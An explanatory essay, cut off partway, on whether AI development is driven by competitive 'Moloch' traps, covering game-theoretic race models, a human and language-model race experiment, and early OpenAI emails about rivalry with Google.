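# Is AI development a product of competitive traps, and can safety keep pace?

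## What a Moloch trap is and what the argument about AI claims

A Moloch trap is a situation in which competition pushes every participant to give up something it values, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a July 2014 essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander also used the term "multipolar trap", and "competitive trap" means the same thing. Since 2023, several writers and speakers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI companies, and the governments behind them, are in a race that few of them would choose, and that they give up safety to stay in it.

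Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed their children in exchange for victory in war. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Ginsberg uses it for modern industrial civilization. Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor for a system that nobody runs. When an arrangement persists even though everyone dislikes it, people look for whoever is responsible, and he argues that often there is no such person.

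### Alexander's examples and his four restraints

One of his examples concerns fish farms, and Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, sets out the numbers in a later rebuttal of the essay. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, and a filter that prevents this costs $300 a month. If everyone filters, each farm earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Every other owner has the same incentive, and once they have all stopped filtering, they earn nothing. An owner who then resumed filtering on his own would lose $299 a month.

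A second example works through natural selection rather than decisions of that kind. Rats land on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats give up art to spend more time scrounging, and slightly fewer of them die in each generation, so eventually no rat makes art. Alexander's example among states is the arms race. Every country would save money if none had an army, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion.

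In each case, competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value. Those who sacrifice it get ahead, the rest must follow or drop out, and everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position but without the thing they valued. Economists and political scientists call it a race to the bottom when rivals match each other's cuts to some standard, such as wages, taxes or, in the case of AI, safety.

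If nothing opposed this process, every society would already live at bare subsistence. Alexander lists four things that hold it back. The first is that resources are sometimes plentiful. When a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it can eat without fighting for a while, and he thinks modern humanity is living through a similar period. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who never lets his slaves sleep gets less work out of them, so the most extreme cruelty isn't the most profitable. The third, which Alexander calls utility maximization, is that winning often depends on pleasing people. A coffee plantation loses customers if it lets quality slide and pickers if it cuts wages too far, and politicians need votes. The fourth is coordination, meaning agreements and some way of enforcing them. Criminal law is one example, and students shunning a classmate for cheating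 is a smaller one.

Alexander thinks technology weakens all four. A plantation that buys coffee-picking robots no longer has to keep its pickers content. Machines can work without sleep. Human families take decades to grow, whereas software minds that could copy themselves would quickly use up any surplus. The effect on coordination is mixed, since the internet helps people organize but also lets them trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be more powerful than any coalition that tried to restrain it. New inventions also create new tradeoffs. Before the steam engine, nobody could pollute the air to produce goods faster.

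These examples are illustrations, not measurements, and some history points the other way. As Artir observes on Nintil, a burst of innovation got rich countries out of the condition of Alexander's rats, in which population always grows until food runs short. Alexander thought that a superintelligence without human values would be the last and worst trap, but that one with human values could end such competition for good, much as a gardener decides what grows in a garden. So he did not conclude that people should leave AI alone.

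### When a race is a trap

Two developers, A and B, are enough to show the mechanism. Each can either race or be careful, which means taking the time to test a model and fix the problems the tests find. The numbers are the developers' payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing, perhaps because it reaches customers first. If B races, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for racing. Racing is one point better for A whatever B does, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Formal models of AI races add more developers and explicit odds of disaster, but many start from a similar conflict.

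Talking does not help here, because even if A convinces B that it will be careful, B's best reply is still to race. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make being careful the better choice, whatever the other player does.

A small change in the numbers produces a different situation, the assurance game, which also goes by the name of stag hunt.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
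| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too, since 4 beats 3. If B races, A still prefers to race. Both developers being careful and both racing can therefore each last, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so A should be careful if *p* is greater than one half. In the first table, being careful is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point whatever *p* is.

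In an assurance game, trust alone is enough to end the race, so anything that builds trust, such as a public commitment or a visit by inspectors, may end it. In the first game, somebody has to change the payoffs. An observer cannot tell which game two developers are playing just from seeing them race.

A race is a trap only if the parties prefer joint restraint to joint racing, each does better by racing, whatever the others do, and nothing enforces restraint.

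People who talk about Moloch often assume that competitors would prefer joint restraint. Artir questions this in a rebuttal on Nintil, using Alexander's example of sweatshop owners who would like to treat workers better but cannot afford to. If the owners don't care much about their workers, they chose the bad conditions, and there is no coordination problem to solve. Similarly, an AI company whose leaders would push ahead even if every rival stopped, say because they expect enormous benefits, may be doing something dangerous, but it is not trapped. These preferences are hard to establish from outside. A company has an obvious motive to describe its race as unavoidable, so what its leaders do when a rival offers to slow down is better evidence than what they say about competition in general.

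A race is an assurance game if each side would hold back when it trusted the other to do the same. If a law or contract already penalizes racing heavily enough, the fish farmers' problem has been solved for the competitors, even if they might be tempted to race without that penalty. Enforcement depends on finding out who has broken the rules. In AI, one way to do this is with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has employee-like access to a developer and checks whether it follows its stated safety practices. An evaluator who can only report her findings doesn't change the payoffs unless customers, investors or regulators act on the report.

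### How the idea reached AI

Liv Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger did much to extend Alexander's idea to AI. Boeree is a poker champion turned science communicator, and Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks. Their long filmed conversation, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, was circulating by early April 2023. In it, they discussed how competition drives AI development and how AI speeds up problems that competition had already caused. The video's description refers viewers to Alexander's essay.

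Boeree then made the case in a TED talk, *The dark side of competition in AI*. She began with everyday cases, such as beauty filters that distort how people see their own bodies and news outlets that compete to be the most sensational, then turned to AI companies that risk sacrificing safety to get ahead. She pointed out that countries have escaped traps by treaty before, and asked companies for a "race to the top". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses that phrase for competition in which rivals match each other's safety improvements.

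When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory approved of nearly all of it but doubted the appeal to leaders. A chief executive who refuses to race might lose the job. On this view, what matters is how much a leader would lose by holding back, and willingness alone may change nothing. The first payoff table supports this view, because good intentions don't change its numbers unless they are strong enough to change what the developer wants.

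Schmachtenberger gave his fullest account a few weeks after the conversation with Boeree, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a discussion of about three hours on AI and the global economy. The host, Nate Hagens, studies energy and growth. Schmachtenberger's central claim is that a technology that gives its users a competitive advantage becomes "obligate". In his example of the plow, a people that refused to yoke and beat oxen, out of respect for the animal, had less surplus food, grew more slowly than neighbors who did, and eventually lost to them.

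He also told Hagens how a market can favor carelessness even if nobody sets out to be careless. People who see mainly the opportunity in a new technology get to market first, earn early revenue that they can spend on lobbying, and end up running large corporations. People who study the risks spend their money on analysis and end up running small nonprofits, and some of them conclude that they should not build the technology at all. This resembles the rat example more than the payoff table, because the field can become less careful without any individual changing course.

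Schmachtenberger thinks that governments, which could step in, are in a trap of their own. Each state wants the economic growth that AI could bring, since growth pays for its military, and fears that if it regulates AI, a rival will not. He describes this as "layers and layers of multipolar traps". Others have reached similar views under other names, including Kristian Rönn, who discussed the AI arms race with Spencer Greenberg in *Darwinian Demons* (2025).

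Put together, the argument about AI has four links:

1. Competition of this kind produced today's AI race.
2. AI strengthens the competition that produced it.
3. The capabilities of AI systems grow faster than law and ethics can respond.
4. Safety therefore falls behind.

The claim about origins mainly concerns frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time) and the states that back them. This historical claim could be false even if racing is dangerous, because curiosity and the hope of profit might have led a single company without competitors to produce much the same technology.

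The claim that AI feeds back into competition rests on AI having many uses. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that AI can help design drones, drugs, propaganda and the chips that run the next AI, whereas a nuclear weapon does not make its owner better at biology. He therefore calls AI "an accelerant" of other dangers as well as a danger in itself. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems; it is "full" if no human takes part. A developer that expected to achieve this first would have a very strong reason not to pause.

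Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to advance faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. This problem is older than AI and would exist without any competitive trap, although a race would make it worse.

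Safety covers the methods, tests and practices that keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through the systems' own conduct. Alignment is the part of safety that tries to make a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. The argument's last step, that safety therefore falls behind, needs more support than it usually gets. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so a company can make money from some kinds of safety work, and Alexander's third restraint still operates there. It is weaker where the harm would fall on people who are not customers, or where nobody would notice until later. If safety does fall behind, one remedy is pacing the frontier, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve so that safety has time to catch up. If the race is a trap, no developer can do that alone without losing ground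 to competitors.

### Are such traps as strong as Alexander thinks?

Artir's rebuttal on Nintil, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, from about the end of 2015, goes through Alexander's essay case by case. Artir mainly objects that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish, which makes it unsurprising that they cannot cooperate. Alexander had imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or complains. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it first. Artir replies that one evening somebody will complain over dinner. The family will not kill one of its own, its members will talk to friends they trust, and people will soon stop following the rule.

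Artir adds that most real dealings are repeated, so people who cheat suffer for it later, and that people build institutions when they see a trap coming. The fish farmers can sign a contract to install filters that binds nobody until all thousand have signed, after which a court enforces it with fines. Each owner can expect $700 a month by signing and nothing by refusing, so they sign. Artir also cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, but acknowledges some evidence of one in employment protection. These findings are useful because standards often did not collapse as the simple story predicts.

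How far this applies to AI depends partly on the payoffs. Artir suggests on Nintil that reducing selfishness from 100 percent to 95 would almost be enough. Suppose each developer in the first table adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of its rival's. If B is careful, A gets 3 + 3*w* from care and 4 + *w* from racing. If B races, A gets 1 + 4*w* from care and 2 + 2*w* from racing. In both cases, care is better for A only if *w* is greater than one half. At *w* = 0.05, racing still wins by 4.05 to 3.15 when B is careful. Less kindness would be needed if racing offered a smaller gain. A little kindness may also be what gets people to draft the contract in the first place, which is closer to what Artir means.

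The same test applies when the game is repeated. Suppose both developers are careful until one of them races, after which both race in every round. Whoever races first gains one point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one half. Fish farmers can meet that condition easily, but it is harder to meet for a developer who believes that the race has a finish line, as Alexander did when he wrote that one superintelligence might pull so far ahead that it could suppress all competition. A developer who expects to win outright doesn't expect any later rounds in which to lose points. Whether AI development has such a finish line is disputed, but believing that it does is enough to weaken the incentive to hold back.

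Another objection is that no court can force states to keep an agreement. Schmachtenberger, who agrees that agreement is the way out of these traps, told Hagens that a state can stop logging in its national forests because it is stronger than any logging company. No one has that power over states, and each side must also worry that the other is secretly breaking the agreement. This objection is much weaker for rival companies in one country, which answer to the same legislature and courts. It also doesn't rule out every agreement between states. Schmachtenberger himself gives the counterexample of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side knows that a first strike would destroy it too. In terms of the payoff tables, fear of retaliation removed the extra point for racing.

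An enforcer strong enough to stop every race would itself be dangerous, because nobody could check its power. Alexander saw a trade-off between poor coordination and tyranny, and Schmachtenberger says much the same about a single body controlling AI. Artir, on Nintil, prefers to rely on many overlapping institutions, each with a limited job, and on some concern for other people. But Artir's optimism doesn't extend to a world of self-copying emulated minds or to a badly made superintelligence, and Artir leaves both problems unsolved.

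## How racing lowers safety in models and experiments

In the payoff tables, a developer could either race or be careful. Formal race models let it choose how careful to be, so they can show how much racing reduces safety and what makes the reduction larger or smaller. Several build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### The leader is only as safe as its lead allows

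In one model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival building it. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival building it is as bad for the team as a disaster.

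Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because winning at safety level *s* is worth *s* to it. The second team has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), since the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It stays back as long as

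*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ.

Subtracting *s* from both sides leaves *se* ≤ Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e* if Δ is smaller than *e*, and complete safety otherwise.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. The second team would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying back and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. Both options are now worth nothing to the second team, because overtaking would mean dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. Without a rival, the leader would choose complete safety in both cases.

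Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra, explaining only that the second team's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk. A preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, derives Δ/*e* as a limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the second team's safety level as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, or Δ/*e* − Δ, which is 0.2 in the first example and 0 in the second. This is exactly the level at which the second team would draw level with the leader. If the second team took more care, the leader could do the same and still win.

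In the formula, the leader's safety doubles when its lead doubles, up to the maximum, and halves when enmity doubles. The formula can't convert an actual lead, such as one country's over another, into a probability of disaster, because nobody measures capability and safety on a common scale.

### Knowing more about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows them all. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to matter more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

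If no team has any information, all *n* teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), unless that exceeds 1, in which case every team is completely safe.

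The other two situations have formulas of their own. Putting a few values into all three gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

In each column, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has no particular reason to cut corners on safety. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. When teams know only their own, the weak ones cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When they know everyone's, the winner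 can be dangerous if just the top two are close. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

More teams usually mean more danger, so the authors suggest encouraging groups to merge. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

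These results assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win, even if it is ahead by a hair, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop both assumptions in a model of two states. They add a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. If the two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

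exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

At *m* = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and 99 percent at *m* = 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model because cutting corners on safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drop precautions to get ahead if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulation from the earlier draft, with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was the more dangerous condition only when *m* was above about 6.

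So the advice to keep capabilities secret holds only for some races, and it is unclear whether AI development is one of them. Emery and colleagues suggest that a lead will be fairly decisive if progress comes mainly from running known algorithms on more computing power, but that luck will matter more if researchers are still searching for the right algorithm.

The race becomes more dangerous when overall safety also depends on the loser's precautions. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, who cut more corners. Each side also has a reason to leave safety work to the other, as countries do with cutting carbon emissions.

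Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, as a historical example. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The calculations showed that this was improbable, though some of the physicists remained uneasy until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. But fear of a rival does not explain all of the haste, because Emery and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

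### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

Making safety easier to achieve or more effective can backfire as a remedy for developers skimping on it in a race, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states.

Their model runs over many periods. In each one, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy one of several versions of a technology. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but increases the danger of a disaster that hurts both sides. Research that makes a version safer also makes it more tempting to deploy, an effect known as risk compensation.

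Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 40 percent risk, and chooses the modest one. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 20 percent. If the state decides the powerful system is now worth the risk and switches, the risk it faces rises from 5 percent to 20 percent, even though neither system has become more dangerous. If researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 3 percent, everyone is better off than at the start. These numbers are only an illustration, but Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. Safety improvements can raise total risk up to a point, after which further improvements always lower it.

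That point comes sooner when enmity is high. Bitter rivals need less of a safety improvement before they deploy a powerful system, and once they are deploying the riskiest version, they have nothing more dangerous to switch to. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between mild rivals, who were holding back because of the danger. The effect of a safety advance depends on what developers do with it, though this doesn't mean that mild rivals should avoid safety research.

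The same model complicates the idea, which follows from *s* = Δ/*e*, that close races are the dangerous ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is worse. A very hostile state that is behind but still capable, however, may cut corners because it has no other way to win, so the danger falls if it catches up. The paper compares such a state to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but near enough to win by cheating.

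### An AI race with human players

These are claims about what rational competitors would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival technology companies. In each round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each choice also paid a small amount in an experimental currency. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 units and its rival earned 0.6.

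A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The company that had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

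Some arithmetic helps to see what kind of game this is. The expected earnings of a company that makes the same choice in every round are as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two reckless companies earn slightly more than two careful ones, so there is no trap, and a rule forcing both to play Safe would reduce each company's earnings by 2.2 units. At 60 percent, the same rule would more than double what each earns when both are reckless. Unconditional restraint can't last at that level, because a company can play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, which beats an always-Safe rival by half a step at very little risk. The game looks like an assurance game only if the choice is between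 always Safe and always Unsafe, since always playing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 48.6, compared with 59 for playing Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that with only those two choices, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk was between about 13 and 52 percent. Above about 92 percent, Safe would earn more whatever the rival did, so a rule would be unnecessary.

The experiment drew on strategies from *To regulate or not* (2020), an earlier race model by Han and three colleagues about when to intervene. Judging by the experiment's payoffs, a rule helps companies in the range where they want joint restraint but can't sustain it, and leaves them somewhat worse off where the danger is small. Those payoffs cover only the companies, so if a setback also hurt bystanders, a rule could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

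Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither hypothesis held. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they would race.

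After seeing this, the researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum. It played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often. So people reacted somewhat to the danger, but raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no visible difference.

The remaining findings are exploratory, since the researchers looked for them after collecting the data. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs to see what came before an Unsafe choice. The clearest predictor was a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round, with a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression. For someone who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. If the chance was 50 percent after a rival's Safe move, it would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one. People who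 opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later, although this link was weaker.

The figure of 0.607 depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. With that type, the figure falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so part of the original association may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next, because each choice reflects everything that has happened in the race so far.

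The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind may well push people to take risks, but this experiment doesn't establish it. In the fullest regression, participants who were further ahead played Unsafe less after a round in which both players had been Safe (−0.296, *p* = 0.048). Leaving out the first-round choice shrinks this coefficient to −0.238, which is no longer significant. In the simpler regressions, which assume that position matters equally whatever the players have just done, leaders play Unsafe slightly more (0.065 or 0.106, neither significant at the usual level). The fullest regression also points toward more Unsafe play by leaders who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival.

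The experiment also doesn't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. Choosing Unsafe paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, so some people may have chosen it for that reason alone.

To interpret the results, the researchers built a model of a population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Players can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then repeat the rival's last move. When copying depends closely on earnings, the model switches abruptly from almost constant Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 percent to almost none at 90 percent. People didn't switch this way, and the model matches their choices best when copying is only loosely tied to earnings and players often switch strategies at random.

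### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study extends their experiment rather than testing it independently. Seven models each played as 60 players in two-player races, and the researchers compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

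| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. These averages don't show how differently the models behaved. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano barely reacted to the risk, playing Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time in the baseline races. Gemini-3-Flash went from 100 percent Unsafe at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently from humans over the course of a race. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns, humans appeared in all of them,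 while most models kept to a few.

A sentence in the prompt could matter more than all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models how the company's executive felt about risk, using one of six descriptions that ranged from cautious to bold. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is therefore hard to attribute a willingness to race to the model itself, since whoever writes the prompt can largely set it.

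They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two smallest OpenAI models in the study. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither showed the steady rise with more competitors that Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest for most conditions. However, the payoffs and prompt length also changed with group size, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

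The models may also have misunderstood the game. The researchers checked comprehension thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. The seven may have done better, but without the same check, a low rate of Unsafe play could reflect either caution or confusion. The researchers call their results exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they used.

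### How much depends on the assumptions

All of this work assumes that safety slows development. In the experiment, the rules make Unsafe 50 percent faster, so the participants' choices aren't evidence of whether real precautions slow a company down. To relax the assumption in the two-team model, suppose that complete precautions lower a team's score by *k* points instead of 1, so that its score is *c* − *ks*. The second team must then cut its safety by Δ/*k* to make up the leader's advantage, and the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4 when *k* = 1 and 0.8 when *k* = 0.5. If *k* is 0.4 or less, the leader can take complete precautions.

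So a race puts precautions at risk when they take a lot of time or money, but others can survive. Months of testing delay a release, while training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it a better product. Stafford and colleagues accept that a design can sometimes serve both competitive advantage and shared safety, and claim only that the two conflict often enough to be worth studying. Their warning about risk compensation still applies, because developers may use the time they save on precautions to build something more dangerous.

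The models also assume that the winner takes most of the benefit. The two-team model includes this assumption in enmity, *e*. If the runner-up still gets 80 percent of the value of a safe AI, *e* is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. A technology that several companies can sell profitably would therefore create much less pressure to cut safety than one that gives the first developer lasting control.

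According to Fernández Domingos and Han, earlier contest experiments found that participants often take more risks when more of the reward goes to the winner or when they are unlikely to win, though results varied with the rules and the participants. Their own experiment always offered the winner the same prize, so it can't show how much Unsafe play a smaller prize would have prevented. Even with no prize, an Unsafe company would have earned more in each round.

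The models and the experiment differ on who suffers when something goes wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If it hurt only the team that caused it, and the other team still got 1 − *e*, the second team would have no reason to overtake the leader as long as 1 − *e* was at least *s* − Δ. The leader could then choose a safety level *s* of up to 1 − *e* + Δ. With a lead Δ of 0.2 and enmity *e* of 0.5, that limit is 0.7, compared with 0.4 when the disaster is shared. At maximum enmity, the limit is 0.2 in both cases.

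Sharing the danger thus makes the race worse at moderate enmity, because a team that could be ruined by its rival's carelessness has less to lose by taking risks of its own.

In the experiment, coming second protected a player from setbacks. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the strategy of starting Safe and then copying the rival does well partly because, against a reckless opponent, it stays half a step behind and never faces a setback. A company that expects a rival's AI to endanger everyone can't protect itself by coming second. Participants' choices may therefore be a reasonable guide to races in which a failure, such as a botched product launch, mainly costs a company its own money, but they are a poor guide to races in which one developer's failure could harm all the others.

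## How far competition between companies produced today's AI

The race models assume that developers are racing. Whether rivalry led companies to build powerful AI in the first place is a historical question. An unusual amount of the evidence is public, because courts have released emails that OpenAI's founders and Microsoft's executives wrote at the time.

Most of the OpenAI emails come from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, brought in 2024 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI published others in its own defense, and a contributor to the forum LessWrong compiled both sets in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Each side had reason to pick emails that helped its case. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).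 The emails are good evidence of what these people told one another, but the verdict did not settle their motives.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the London lab led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. OpenAI opened that December.

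In the email, Altman gives a rival as the reason for starting a new lab, but he doesn't seem to have tested the premise behind that reason. The published emails don't show him or Musk asking Google whether it would slow down if others did. Altman did promise to support regulation, but a month later he suggested holding back a letter calling for it until the lab was under way.

OpenAI's founders most feared that one company would control AI. Musk wrote in 2016 that they had created OpenAI to keep the technology's power out of the hands of "any one company or person", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". A decade later he gave a more personal reason in court, testifying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over future digital life (Fortune, 2026). Testimony from a plaintiff deserves less weight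 than emails from the time, but both suggest that OpenAI was founded in response to Google.

OpenAI's founders also used Google as a standard for how much to spend. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to announce $100 million in funding, but Musk told them to say $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

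### From donations to billions

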